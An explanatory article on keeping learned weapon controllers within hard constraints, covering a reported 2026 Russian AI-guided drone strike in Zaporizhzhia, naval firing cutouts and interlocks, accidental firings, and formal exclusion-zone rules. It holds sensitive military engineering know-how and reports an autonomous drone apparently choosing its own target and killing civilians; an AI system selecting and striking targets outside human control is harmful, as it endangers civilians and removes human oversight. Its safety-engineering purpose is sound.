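# Hard constraints that no operator or software mode can override on learned weapon controllers

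## Learned controllers, weapon functions and hard constraints

A learned weapon controller is control software whose behaviour comes partly from training on data, rather than entirely from rules written by engineers as in older systems. It may steer the vehicle, aim the weapon or select the target. Hard constraints are fixed limits on this software that must hold at all times, even when they hinder the mission. The usual example is an exclusion zone, a region that the vehicle may not enter or the weapon may not fire into.

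On 6 July 2026 a small fixed-wing Russian drone flew into the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia with about five others. Human operators had sent it towards a petrol station 14 km from the front line, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, which draws on a New York Times investigation of 24 August. The onboard software then apparently chose what to hit there, most likely propane tanks. The drone missed the station, struck the wall of an apartment building and exploded, killing three civilians. It had no radio link, so nobody could have called it back.

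The word "apparently" is needed because the account comes from Ukrainian commanders, drone specialists and forensic investigators, and Russian authorities have not publicly acknowledged the incident, as Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* noted. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists their evidence. The drones carried cameras but no antennas, and none of the group was transmitting. Investigators also found Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, minicomputers that cost a few hundred dollars, and one of these held unencrypted terrain images and code for the kinds of object the drone should attack. The code is better evidence of target selection than the missing antennas, because a drone without an antenna might be flying a preprogrammed route, as Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* pointed out. But the two intact drones that the reporters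 saw came from earlier attacks, and the wreckage of the fatal one does not appear in the New York Times article. The evidence that drones of this type can select their own targets therefore looks fairly good, but it is weaker for this particular drone on that day.

The strike was probably not an isolated case. Three days before it, *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* (Zakharchenko, 2026) reported that Russia had begun deploying an autonomous version of its Molniya attack drone there in large numbers. Ukraine has also run tests, and the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. warns of ‘moral red line’ on killer robots* mentions an experiment two years earlier in which fully autonomous Ukrainian drones reportedly killed Russian soldiers.

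The drone failed to manoeuvre around a building near the petrol station, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*. If that is right, these three people died because of how the software flew the drone, not because of which target it chose, and a rule about which objects the drone may select would not have changed the flight path. People rather than software chose the petrol station, so an exclusion zone around it would have had to bind the operators as well.

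### Four functions

A weapon's functions can be split into moving, pointing, selecting a target and releasing force. Software can take over any of these without taking over the others.

In last-mile autonomy, as soldiers call it, an operator finds and designates the target, and software moves and points the weapon for the final seconds, often because jamming has cut the radio link. Both armies in Ukraine now use this routinely. Hindustan Times reported on a Ukrainian test in September 2026 in which each drone had to lock on to a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 m and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. The defence ministry said that a human still decides whether to use the technology. With Ukrainian interceptor drones, according to Outlook India (2026), the operator likewise selects the incoming aircraft and gives the command to engage, and the interceptor does the rest.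 Journalists have described the Israeli system Lavender as reversing these roles, with software proposing targets and people approving them, but the Israeli military rejects this description and calls Lavender a database.

According to the Ukrainian account, software performed all four functions at Zaporizhzhia. The functions also overlap in a drone that is itself the warhead, because steering the airframe aims the weapon and reaching the target amounts to releasing it.

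Official definitions of an autonomous weapon require that it select and engage a target without further human intervention, so a drone that only navigates by itself does not qualify. An engineer who has to keep a machine out of a zone has to consider all four functions, because any of them can carry it in. No treaty yet settles which functions need limits. In November 2026 states gave themselves two years to draft an instrument but no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

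### What a learned policy is

A learned policy is a function, usually a neural network, that turns sensor readings into commands. A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, which are stored numbers set during training. It then adds up the results, applies a fixed function to the sum and sends the output to the next layer.

Developers train a vision system by showing it thousands of images until it recognises broad categories such as "military truck" or "person", the examples given in International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*. For steering, a common method is reinforcement learning. The network issues commands in a simulator, a reward function scores the results, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to favour commands that scored well, over thousands to millions of simulated runs. *A Practical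 Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting networks for satellites, and most of the description also applies to weapon controllers. Such networks are usually small, with two to six hidden layers of 32 to 512 units. After training, the weights typically stay fixed, and the same reading always produces the same command.

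Reading the code of a learned policy does not show whether it obeys a constraint. The code is only a loop that multiplies and adds, and the same loop could run a policy that avoids hospitals or one that flies at them. The difference lies in the weights. Two hidden layers of 32 units are joined by about a thousand weights, and six layers of 512 units by about 1.3 million. In a hand-written controller, an engineer can look for the line that forbids firing into a given zone. A network has no such line, and usually no single weight that does the same job.

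Testing every input is not feasible either. Ten sensor readings with a hundred levels each make 10²⁰ combinations, which would take about three million years to test at a million per second, and a camera frame contains far more than ten readings. A deterministic policy can therefore still surprise its makers in a situation that training did not cover. Hobbs and colleagues add that conventional spacecraft testing mostly establishes that code executes correctly on the flight hardware. These tests often use recorded data, so the controller's commands never affect what the sensors read next. A policy can pass such a test and still steer somewhere dangerous, because in flight every command changes the next reading.

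The module the Ukrainian investigators recovered showed them which categories of target the designers had trained the drone to attack. But they could not look up which shapes, at which angle and in which light, the network would classify as a propane tank. People in Zaporizhzhia have put up plastic sheets at odd angles around their tanks to try to confuse the recognition software, and whether that works has to be tested by experiment.

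### Hard constraints and soft ones

*Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021), a review of the field, expresses a safety limit as a function $c(x, u, w)$ of the state $x$ (position, speed, heading), the command $u$ and disturbances $w$ such as wind. Let a value of zero or less mean "allowed". A hard constraint then requires

$$c(x_k, u_k, w_k) \le 0 \quad \text{at every time step } k.$$

For a 500 m zone around a hospital, $c$ could be 500 minus the vehicle's distance from the hospital in metres. At 600 m, $c$ is −100 and the system is within the limit. At 499 m, $c$ is 1 and the system has broken the limit, however small the breach or valuable the target.

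The review also defines a probabilistic version, in which the condition must hold with some probability $p$. Even with $p$ = 0.999 at each step, a controller that takes ten steps a second could violate the condition in an average of 36 steps per hour of operation and still meet the requirement.

A soft constraint penalizes violations and lets the controller weigh the penalty against other goals. One form, common in reinforcement learning, caps the expected amount of violation at a budget (*A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, 2026). Because the cap applies to an average, a policy allowed one second per flight inside a prohibited zone could stay out on 999 flights, spend 1,000 seconds inside on the next, and still be within budget.

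Another form of soft constraint adds a slack variable, which measures how far the controller oversteps the limit, and penalizes it. For convex problems (a mathematically well-behaved class), a large enough penalty is "exact": the soft version gives the same answer as the hard one whenever any solution satisfies the hard constraint, and oversteps only when none does. There are still two reasons to insist on a hard constraint. First, somebody has to set the penalty high enough in advance, and a person or mode that can lower it can let the controller trade entry to the zone against its other objectives. Second, when no allowed command exists, the vehicle is about to enter the zone, and a soft constraint lets it go in a little. A hard constraint does not create a way out, but it forces the designer to decide beforehand what the machine will do in that case.

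*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends hard constraints where a single violation would be catastrophic, and soft constraints for exploration in simulation, for preferences, and for violations from which the system can recover. Firing into a hospital would be catastrophic, so it calls for a hard constraint. The review also notes that hard constraints require accurate models and a problem that has a solution, and that they make the system more cautious, ruling out some harmless actions.

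The envelope is the set of states and commands that all the hard constraints allow. Adding a zone can only shrink it.

### Where an override can come from

"Hard" in this sense describes the controller's calculation, and an engineer can delete a hard constraint as easily as a soft one. A limit that nobody can set aside therefore needs a further property: it must withstand overrides, meaning any action by a person or by software that lets the system act outside the envelope. An override need not be deliberate. It can come from:

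- the policy, which outputs a command that leads out of the envelope, perhaps because of an unfamiliar camera image;
- the operator, who steers into the zone by hand or enters a destination inside it;
- a commander, who orders the limit lifted for one mission, possibly for a reason that seems good at the time;
- a software mode (training, test, emergency) in which the check does not run;
- a maintenance action, when a technician disables a part for a repair and it stays disabled;
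- an update that replaces the policy, the map or the limit itself.

Software changes are already routine. The YFQ-44A, an uncrewed jet Anduril is building for the US Air Force, has switched between two firms' autonomy programs in mid-flight. According to Hindustan Times, this means new tactics can be added through software updates without changing the aircraft. If a limit existed in only one of those programs, switching to the other would remove it, even if nobody had decided to do so.

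This is a reason to put the limit low in the control chain. Hobbs and colleagues describe this chain as running from the operator's intent through mission planning, route and trajectory to the commands that drive the actuators, which physically move the vehicle. A check at the bottom catches a bad command whichever layer produced it. But a motor speed command doesn't specify where the vehicle is heading, so the lower the check sits, the more it needs its own information about where the vehicle and the zone are.

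### Withholding and acting

A limit can forbid an action, such as firing, or require one, such as turning away. Each of the four functions can need both kinds of limit.

| Function | Limit that withholds | Limit that must act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moving | Refuse a destination inside the zone | Turn, brake or land before the boundary |
| Pointing | Stop the turret short of the forbidden arc | Swing the turret away when the vehicle turns beneath it |
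| Selecting a target | Reject the candidate | Break off an attack that has begun |
| Releasing force | Refuse release permission, the final yes-or-no signal without which the weapon cannot fire | Divert a munition already in flight |

A limit that works by withholding fire usually has a safe default. If the position sensor fails or the computer crashes, permission to fire stays withheld and the weapon does not fire. Holding fire always satisfies the limit, so the case discussed earlier, a hard constraint with no solution, cannot arise. Firing cutouts, which interrupt the firing circuit while a gun points in a forbidden direction, rely on this default. It keeps people in the forbidden zone safe from the gun, but a gun that defends a ship against missiles protects nobody while it is prevented from firing.

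Turning away is harder because it takes time, room and working equipment. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air. At 30 m/s and a 45-degree bank, its turning circle has a radius of about 92 m, so an aircraft flying head-on towards a long straight boundary has to start turning at least that far away. At 50 m, every available command takes the aircraft across the boundary, although it has not yet broken any rule. Turning away from one zone may also lead into another. If the computer crashes, there is no obvious default command, since flying straight, circling and diving may each end in the wrong place.

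*Safe Learning in Robotics* observes that limits on commands are typically hard while limits on states may be soft, apparently because a controller sets its commands directly but influences its position only through physics and over time. A withholding limit can do only so much in a weapon like the Zaporizhzhia drone. Even if the limit had ruled out every target, the drone would still have come down over a city with explosives aboard, and without a radio link no person could have chosen where.

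### Three questions

Any proposed limit on a learned controller then has to face three questions.

A hard constraint has to be written exactly enough for a computer to evaluate it. A computer can evaluate "Stay 500 m from these coordinates" directly, but it can evaluate "Do not attack civilians" only if civilians are first recognised, probably by another learned function with errors of its own.

To enforce the limit whatever the policy outputs, the system needs a filter, a component between the policy and the actuators that passes, changes or replaces commands. The filter has to work even for the worst possible output, because nobody can rule out that output by reading the code.

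Even if a limit is exact and perfectly enforced, people or software may still be able to switch it off, for example through a menu option. The general solution is to hold the limit in separate hardware that the operator, the software modes and ordinary updates cannot alter. Designers still need a way to correct a limit that turns out to be wrong.

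## Firing cutouts, limit stops and interlocks in existing weapons

A gun on a ship can often swing far enough to hit the ship itself. Navies were already fitting hardware to prevent this a century ago, when people did all the aiming. Halsey's 1925 patent application, *Gun firing mechanism*, describes guns with stops that kept them from turning or rising past certain angles. The stops protected the superstructure, but the crew could not keep the gun on an aeroplane that zigzagged in from behind the ship. Halsey proposed letting the gun follow the aeroplane anywhere and disconnecting the trigger while a shot might hit the ship.

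Engineers still choose between limit stops, which block the gun's movement, and firing cutouts, which let it move but prevent it from firing.

### From the ship's outline to a metal cam

The US Navy textbook *Naval Ordnance and Gunnery* explains how to make a cutout for a 5-inch gun. The crew has to do this after the gun is aboard, because every gun has different structure around it. They put a boresight into the barrel to see where the bore is pointing. Then they turn the gun in steps and find, at each bearing, the lowest elevation at which the line of fire clears the ship. They plot these points and draw a line through them, which separates the safe directions from the danger zones.

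The shipyard then copies the plot onto a cam, in this case a flat metal disc. Bearing runs around the disc and elevation runs along its radius, highest near the centre and lowest at the edge. Machinists cut away the metal for safe firing directions and leave it in place for dangerous ones.

The disc turns by the same angle as the gun, and a plunger slides towards the disc's centre or edge as the gun rises or falls, so the plunger always rests on the spot that represents the gun's direction. If the plunger climbs onto raised metal, it pushes a lever that opens a switch in the firing circuit.

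The result is a hard constraint in metal. Call the bearing $\beta$, the elevation $\varepsilon$ and the lowest safe elevation at that bearing $\varepsilon_{\min}(\beta)$. The gun can fire only when

$$c(\beta, \varepsilon) = \varepsilon_{\min}(\beta) - \varepsilon \le 0.$$

If a shot clears the bridge only above 25 degrees, a gun at 20 degrees gives $c$ = 5 and the circuit stays open.

The boundary needs a margin. For guns of 5 inches and larger, the line of the bore must miss fixed structure by at least one calibre (the bore's diameter). For 40-mm guns the textbook specifies 8 degrees, because these guns keep firing briefly after the cutout acts. A mount turning at, say, 40 degrees a second covers 8 degrees in a fifth of a second, so the margin has to allow for the mount's fastest swing. A margin based on how human gunners usually swing the gun could be too small for a learned policy that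 swings it at full speed.

Someone must also decide what to protect. The Navy's rules assume that the crew has removed handrails and lifelines, and exclude rigging and antennas, because protecting these would shrink the field of fire. Crews must arrange peacetime target practice to avoid hitting such things, but accept the damage in war. The cam also doesn't protect people standing in the gun's blast area. A fixed limit therefore settles the trade-off between safety and usefulness during design, and neither the gunner nor the software can change it during a fight.

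### Blocking the movement instead

A firing cutout only has to open a switch, but a limit stop has to slow a heavy gun mount that can't halt at once. In the naval system that Integrated Publishing's *System Alignment* describes, one cam starts the stop as the mount approaches a forbidden zone, and another controls how quickly the power drive slows down. Turning and elevating need different rates of deceleration, so their cams have different shapes.

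A cutout also suits a learned policy better than a stop in one respect, because it doesn't affect how the gun moves. A policy trained on a freely moving gun may behave oddly when a stop holds the gun still, since its commands no longer have the effects they had in training.

But a stop still limits the gun's movement when something other than the aimer moves it. In October 2007 the South African army lined up eight 35-mm anti-aircraft guns, 20 metres apart, for an exercise at Lohatla. The gun on the far right jammed and technicians repaired it. When its crew resumed firing, it swung to the left and fired along the line, killing nine soldiers and injuring 15. The defence minister told parliament that in electric mode a computer kept the barrels within preset boundaries (Lekota, 2007, *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka*). That day the guns were in manual mode, in which the crew aims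 the gun and clamps the barrel.

*Lekota* (Semono, 2008) reported that a board of inquiry blamed a mechanical failure where a selector lever met the gearbox that turns the gun, and that it found sheared pins in ten of the army's 48 guns of this type. Richard Young, an outside expert, disputed the claim that nobody had been negligent. In *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008), he said that end-stops, which would have confined the gun to its arc and disconnected its power, seemed to have been missing. He based this on "information at hand", so it is a plausible claim rather than a finding. The minister's own account does establish that the computerised boundary applied in only one mode, and that the army was using the other.

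A cutout would probably have blocked the burst too, whatever made the gun swing, if its danger zone had covered the neighbouring guns and it had followed the barrel's actual position. *Naval Ordnance and Gunnery* describes the cam of one 5-inch mount as following the orders sent to the gun, while Integrated Publishing's *Firing Equipment (General)* gives the gun's position as the input. If a gearbox breaks and the gun moves without an order, a cam that follows orders doesn't move, and the firing circuit stays closed, so the gun can still fire.

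### The interlock chain

Direction is one of several things that have to be right before a gun fires. The loading equipment must be clear of the recoiling parts, for example, and the breechblock must be fully closed. Each condition has an interlock, a switch or signal that permits firing only while the condition holds. Firing voltage reaches the round only after all of them are satisfied. The simplest way to build this is to wire the switches in series, and in logic it is an AND:

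$$F = t \cdot s_1 \cdot s_2 \cdots s_n.$$

Here $F$ is the release permission, $t$ is 1 when the trigger is pressed and 0 otherwise, and each $s_i$ is 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. If $s_1$ is the cutout, then $s_1 = 0$ in a danger zone, so $F = 0$ whether or not the trigger is pressed.

This argument does not depend on who or what presses the trigger. *Gunnery Officer*, a US Navy training text, describes how sailors can control the same naval gun from more than one station. The gun does not need a new cam when control passes between stations. The B-29 bomber of the Second World War had a computerised system for aiming its turrets, with cams to stop the guns from hitting the bomber's own wings and tail. A neural network could take over the aiming in the same way. It would control the gun's aim and trigger, and might do so badly, but it could not fire into a danger zone. An engineer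 can show this without inspecting the network, retraining it or predicting its commands.

The cutout can also be tested thoroughly, because its only two inputs are bearing and elevation. A map with one-degree steps over 360 degrees of bearing and 90 degrees of elevation has 32,400 directions. A learned policy has far too many possible inputs to test as thoroughly.

The guarantee holds only if the policy cannot alter the switch or the angle that drives it, and every route to firing passes through the switch. Most old turret guns of 6 inches and larger did not meet the second condition, because the cam opened only the electrical circuit. The crew could still fire by percussion, with a mechanical blow, and had only a warning light to stop them. Switches that bypass interlocks in battle create a similar route. McConkie, Bushor and Filo, in *Safety Process for Navy Gun and Ammunition Systems*,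 list the Navy's order of preference for dealing with a hazard: design it out, add a safety device, add a warning, and finally rely on procedures and training. The turret guns had a safety device for electrical firing but only a warning for percussion firing. A gunner can obey a warning light, but the light has no effect on a policy that does not receive it as an input.

Halsey's design closed both routes. The same plate that broke the electrical circuit also disconnected the foot pedal from the firing latch.

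Because every switch in the chain must close before the gun can fire, any failed switch can keep the gun from firing. If a chain has 20 switches and each works 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, the chain works about 98% of the time. Such equipment faults often cause more misfires than bad ammunition does, according to Integrated Publishing's *Gun Operation and Misfire Procedures*, but they at least leave the gun in its safe default, unable to fire.

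Some faults can let a gun fire when it should be blocked. A short circuit can carry voltage past an open switch, and if the lever under a naval cam jams, the switch may never open. *Fire control mechanism* (Clark and Sisson, 1945) describes an aircraft device that addresses the second problem. A contact pin follows the gun's movement across a metal surface, which is insulated in the areas that represent the tail, the wing and the sweep of the propeller. Firing current has to flow through the pin and the metal, so the gun cannot fire if the pin breaks.

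### Checking a cutout before firing

*Naval Ordnance and Gunnery* gives a procedure for testing a firing cutout with only a voltmeter. The crew makes sure the gun is unloaded, points it in a safe direction and completes the firing circuit, at which point the meter should show a voltage. They then move the gun into a danger zone, where the meter should read zero, and go in and out of the zone at various points to check that the switch acts in the right places. The first reading is essential because a dead circuit would read zero everywhere, so the cutout would seem to work in the danger zone even if it didn't.

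For later 5-inch guns, *Information Sheet Number: 1.13*, a US Navy lesson on pre-fire checks, describes a test in which the crew loads a case without a primer, holds the firing key closed and moves the gun into several unsafe zones. A lamp marked "FIRING ZONE NOT CLEAR" should light. The crew then returns the gun to a safe bearing and fires a primer to confirm that the circuit works. They repeat the test for the local and emergency firing circuits, which matters because a working cutout on one circuit doesn't show that the cutouts on the others work. In combat, crews follow these precautions only as far as time allows.

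The textbook attributes every case of a ship shooting into its own superstructure to negligence by the crew, who had cut or aligned the cams wrongly or had let the mechanism stop working. This is the Navy's judgement of its own sailors, given without figures, but it places the weakness in upkeep rather than in the principle.

Newer weapons store no-fire zones in software. *Equipment Piece of the Week Common Remotely Operated Weapon Station CROWS* (2012) notes that the US Army's remotely operated CROWS machine-gun mount has programmable no-fire zones. Soldiers can redraw these zones in minutes, whereas a new cam has to be made in a machine shop. The mount's manual, *TM 9-1090-219-10*, warns soldiers not to rely on software alone to detect the zones. They must check by eye that the zones are active and that people are clear.

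### Nine firings that nobody wanted

US Naval Surface Force commanders reviewed three years of near-miss reports and found at least nine cases in which a ship had fired a weapon by accident or in the wrong direction. *Afloat Weapons Negligent Discharges*, from the Naval Safety Center (now the Naval Safety Command), summarises the cases. The weapons ranged from 7.62-mm machine guns to 5-inch guns and a Standard Missile. Every case occurred during maintenance, a change of weapons condition or a scheduled firing exercise.

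| Cause | Could a cutout for the ship's structure have prevented it? | What else could |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The crew fired when they did not mean to | Only if the gun was pointing at the ship | An interlock that keeps the circuit open during maintenance |
| Last-minute settings or commands moved the weapon off its target | Only if the new direction crossed the ship | A cutout that allows only the safe bearing for that exercise |
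| The crew fired before final authorisation | No, since the direction may have been correct | A switch that only the authorising officer can close |
| Inexperience and poor supervision | It could not remove the cause, but it would block a shot into the ship whoever erred | Training, qualified supervisors |
| False urgency | The same, unless the crew had skipped the cutout check | More time in the schedule |

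The Naval Safety Center attributes all nine to personnel error and adds that the weapons worked as designed. Both statements can be true, but the second row of the table describes a design choice. Officers designate a safe bearing before an exercise. A programmable zone could have blocked firing on every other bearing, so that a last-minute command would have turned the gun without firing it. The centre's advice covers qualifications, risk checklists, time, team backup and training, which all belong to the least preferred of the four methods that McConkie and colleagues list.

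### What the cam leaves out

The cam stores only directions relative to the ship, so its danger zones turn with the ship. This works for a mast but not for a hospital on shore, because a zone fixed to the ground also requires the ship's position and heading. The cam doesn't account for range or for what is beyond the ship. The B-29's cams protected the bomber from its own guns, but according to Henry, writing for Warfare History Network, the guns could still fire on other bombers in the formation.

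More switches in the chain do not solve this problem if a person or a classifier has to judge whether the target is hostile. Just after midnight on 2 October 1992, during a NATO exercise, the US carrier *Saratoga* launched two Seasparrow missiles at the Turkish ship *Muavenet*, about three miles away, killing five of its crew, including the commanding officer. Naval Safety Command's *Shipboard Missile Firing Mishap* describes how officers ordered a simulated attack without telling the missile operators, whom a supervisor had just woken, that it was a drill. One operator asked whether it was real, and a colleague who had not been briefed either told him that it was. The operators then set the arming switches, turned the safety plugs, and pressed the button that authorised firing and then the one that fired. They had met every condition in the chain, but they had no independent way to find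 out whose ship it was.

Software that labelled the target would feed the same chain, and a wrong label would pass through it just as easily. In December 2024 the cruiser *Gettysburg* mistook fighter jets from its own strike group for enemy missiles and fired at two of them. The crew of one jet ejected before the missile hit. The Durango Herald reported that investigators largely blamed poor training and too much reliance on technology. No cam could have marked that direction as forbidden in advance, because firing that way was dangerous only while the jets were there.

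## Writing an exclusion zone as a condition a machine can check

An engineer has to define an exclusion zone around a building on shore in numbers that a computer can compare with the vehicle's position and the place where a shot would land. A cutout cam cannot enforce such a zone.

Armed forces already mark exclusion zones on maps in a form close to what a machine could check. *JP 3-09*, the US military's joint doctrine on fire support, defines a no-fire area as one that neither friendly fire nor its effects may enter. A unit preferably draws the area along terrain that people can recognise, but it may instead list grid coordinates or give a radius around a point. It also marks when the area takes effect. A learned controller needs the coordinates, because a program can't use a landmark such as a riverbank the way a gunner can. Civil drone operators in Britain already supply coordinates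 under the UK CAA's *AMC1 to Article 11 Conducting a UK Specific Operation Risk Assessment*. They give the regulator latitudes and longitudes, as a centre with a radius or as a polygon, plus the vertical extent.

### Signed distance

*PCARNN–DCBF* (Yu and Scheidegger, 2025) keeps simulated road vehicles inside a geofence (a virtual boundary) by using the signed distance to its edge, which is positive on the permitted side, zero on the edge and negative on the forbidden side. A test of whether the vehicle is inside the shape would change its result only when the vehicle crossed the edge, which is too late to brake.

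For a circular exclusion zone with centre $q$ and radius $R$, the signed distance of a vehicle at position $p$ is

$$d(p) = \lVert p - q \rVert - R.$$

This is the earlier constraint function $c$ with its sign reversed, so "allowed" now means zero or more.

For a polygon, the program measures the distance to every edge and keeps the smallest. To find the sign, it draws a ray from the vehicle in any direction and counts the edges the ray crosses. An odd number means the vehicle is inside. Yu and Scheidegger treat inside as positive because their vehicles have to stay in. For an exclusion zone, the engineer flips the sign. If there are several zones, the program uses the smallest signed distance, so a vehicle 120 m from one zone and 15 m from another has a margin of 15 m.

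### "Always" in words and symbols

The condition $d(p) \ge 0$ describes a single moment, and a hard constraint has to hold at all of them. Temporal logic, an extension of ordinary logic to statements about time, has an operator for this, usually written as a box. The formula $\Box \varphi$ ("always $\varphi$") is true if $\varphi$ is true now and at every later moment. The exclusion zone becomes

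$$\Box\,\big(d(p) \ge 0\big).$$

The temporal operator "eventually", written $\Diamond$, is too weak for an exclusion zone because it requires only that $\varphi$ is true at some moment. A drone could fly through a hospital's airspace, come out the other side and still satisfy $\Diamond\,(d(p) \ge 0)$.

Many zones apply only for a time. If a zone is in force from $t_1$ to $t_2$, the rule is

$$\Box\,\big(t_1 \le t \le t_2 \;\rightarrow\; d(p) \ge 0\big),$$

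where the arrow means "if … then". Outside the time window the "if" part is false, and the rule demands nothing.

A monitor on the vehicle can detect a breach of an "always" rule when it happens, but it cannot establish that the rule will hold in the future. For that, an engineer needs an argument about how the vehicle moves and what its controller does. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) write each constraint as "always $\varphi(x) \ge 0$" and define a state as safe only if the controller can keep the system within the constraints from then on.

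Computers also check only at intervals, whereas "always" includes the time between checks. A drone flying at 50 m/s with one position reading a second can cross a zone 40 m wide without a reading inside it, if one reading comes 5 m before the zone and the next 5 m after it. The monitor for autonomous aircraft in *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off* (2020) addresses this by checking whether a line from the last position to the current one crosses an edge of the geofence. This detects the breach only after it has happened. *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft* (2024) extends the method by computing the distance to each edge and estimating the time until a breach, which leaves some time to act.

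### The vehicle, the aim point and the effects

"Keep the weapon out of the zone" can mean three things. The vehicle condition requires the vehicle to stay outside the zone. The aim condition requires its aim point to stay outside. The effects condition requires every place the shot might affect to be outside, including places it could hit if it goes astray and places that blast or fragments could reach.

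| Situation | Vehicle outside? | Aim point outside? | Effects outside? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A gun 2 km away aims at the hospital | Yes | No | No |
| A drone flies over the hospital to a target 3 km beyond | No | Yes | Yes |
| A gun 2 km away aims just outside the hospital's fence | Yes | Yes | No |

An ordinary drone geofence enforces only the vehicle condition, so it would let the guns in the first and last rows fire. The effects condition is the one that matches the wording of *JP 3-09*. If $E$ is the set of all points that the shot could affect, the condition is

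$$d(z) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every point } z \text{ in } E.$$

If $E$ is a circle of radius $r$ around the aim point $a$, this reduces to $d(a) \ge r$, which takes as little computation to check as the other two. The circle must be large enough to allow for aiming error. For a gun with a flat trajectory, a circle is probably the wrong shape, since a miss can travel a long way past the target.

For a drone that is itself the warhead, the three conditions are nearly the same. The drone might fall early and explode anywhere along its flight path, so the whole path needs the margin for effects. At Zaporizhzhia the drone missed the petrol station and hit a wall nearby, so an aim condition that protected only the apartment building might have been satisfied until the explosion.

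Release permission then takes the same form as the chain of interlocks on a naval gun:

$$F = t \wedge s_{\text{vehicle}} \wedge s_{\text{aim}} \wedge s_{\text{effects}} \wedge s_{\text{data}}.$$

Here $\wedge$ means "and", $t$ is the command to fire, and $s_{\text{data}}$ is true when the position data are present and recent. Each zone adds its own conditions. If the aim point lies in $E$, the effects condition implies the aim condition, but a designer may keep both as a cross-check. The hard constraint is $\Box\,(\text{fire} \rightarrow F)$, which means that $F$ must be true whenever the weapon fires but may be false at other times.

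Missing data must make $s_{\text{data}}$, and therefore $F$, false. The geofence example in *Type-safe Monitoring of Parameterized Streams* (2026) raises an alarm if the aircraft crosses the boundary, but the alarm evaluates to "false" whenever a condition on the GPS data fails. For an alarm, this avoids a false warning. But if an engineer reused the line in a release permission and read "no alarm" as "clear to fire", the weapon could fire when its position is unknown.

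### The buffer in front of the zone

Like the aircraft that had to start turning well before the boundary, a vehicle has to start braking while $d$ is still well above zero, and the engineer has to work out how far above.

Take a vehicle heading straight for the edge at speed $v$. Three things use up distance:

- The vehicle may be closer to the edge than its sensors indicate, by up to the position error $e$.
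- Between the reading and the moment the brakes bite, a delay $\tau$ passes, and the vehicle covers $v\tau$.
- Braking at a steady rate $b$ takes a time $v/b$. The average speed during braking is $v/2$, so the vehicle covers $v^2/(2b)$.

The rule is therefore

$$\Box\left(d(p) \ge e + v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2b}\right).$$

At 20 m/s, with a position error of 5 m, a delay of 0.5 s and braking of 4 m/s², the buffer is

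$$5 + 0.5 \times 20 + \frac{20^2}{2 \times 4} = 5 + 10 + 50 = 65 \text{ m}.$$

Braking accounts for most of this distance, and braking distance grows with the square of the speed. At 10 m/s the same vehicle needs 22.5 m, and at 40 m/s it needs 225 m. A fixed buffer would have to be wide enough for the top speed, so it would keep a slow vehicle out of a lot of ground it could safely enter. The formula also gives the maximum speed at any distance from the edge. At 30 m, this vehicle may travel at no more than about 12 m/s.

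A fixed warning time has a similar weakness. *Type-safe Monitoring of Parameterized Streams* sets the minimum time to the boundary at 5, presumably in seconds. For the vehicle above, five seconds' warning is enough only up to about 35 m/s.

Civil drone operators use the same sum. Dronedesk's *Drone flight geography calculator*, based on a guide from the German aviation authority, adds up terms for position and map errors, the distance flown during the reaction time, and a stopping distance of $v^2/(2g\tan\varphi)$, where $g$ is gravitational acceleration and $\varphi$ is the angle at which a rotorcraft tilts back to brake. The last term is the braking formula again, because a rotorcraft that holds its height at this tilt slows down at $g\tan\varphi$. Braking of 4 m/s² corresponds to a tilt of about 22 degrees. A fixed-wing aircraft has to turn instead, and at a bank angle of $\varphi$ its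 turning radius is $v^2/(g\tan\varphi)$, twice the rotorcraft's stopping distance. At 30 m/s and 45 degrees, the rotorcraft stops in 46 m and the fixed-wing aircraft needs the 92 m calculated earlier, so a fixed-wing drone that relied on the rotorcraft formula would start its turn too late.

The 65 m buffer keeps the vehicle itself out of the zone but doesn't allow for the effects of a weapon going off. An armed vehicle therefore needs a further margin, which the responsible safety authority has to set for each weapon. For a drone carrying a warhead, the engineer adds that margin to the buffer along the whole route.

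The sum also assumes that the brakes work. FOCA's *How to apply for an Operational Authorisation* (2025), guidance from the Swiss civil aviation office, assumes that an off-the-shelf drone fails about once in 100 flight hours. Where a stray drone would put more people at risk, such as near a crowd of 20,000, the chance that it leaves its approved volume must be below one in 10,000 per flight hour, and no single failure may take it beyond an outer buffer. The "always" in the formula therefore applies only to a working vehicle, and a specification also needs a limit on how often the vehicle may fail.

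### Heights, hours and moving zones

*DesCert* (2022), a project on designing software for certification, describes a "tin-can" geofence for a small helicopter drone: a cylinder centred on the launch point, with one check on the distance from the centre and one on the altitude. To stay inside the cylinder, the drone has to pass both checks. To stay out of the same cylinder, it only has to be far enough away *or* high enough:

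$$\text{keep in: } (r \le R) \wedge (h \le H), \qquad \text{keep out: } (r \ge R) \vee (h \ge H).$$

Here $r$ is the horizontal distance from the centre, $h$ is the altitude and $\vee$ means "or". If a programmer turned the keep-in fence into a keep-out fence by reversing the two inequalities but kept the "and", every low-flying drone would break the rule, however far away it was.

A ceiling on the zone helps only with the vehicle condition. A drone at 500 m may be safely above a zone that ends at 300 m, but anything it drops will fall through the ceiling, so the aim and effects conditions need a zone with no ceiling.

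The specification also has to define what height is measured from. *DesCert* uses the launch site, and the British rules allow height above ground or altitude above sea level. A drone 100 m above its launch site is only 40 m above a hilltop that is 60 m higher than the site.

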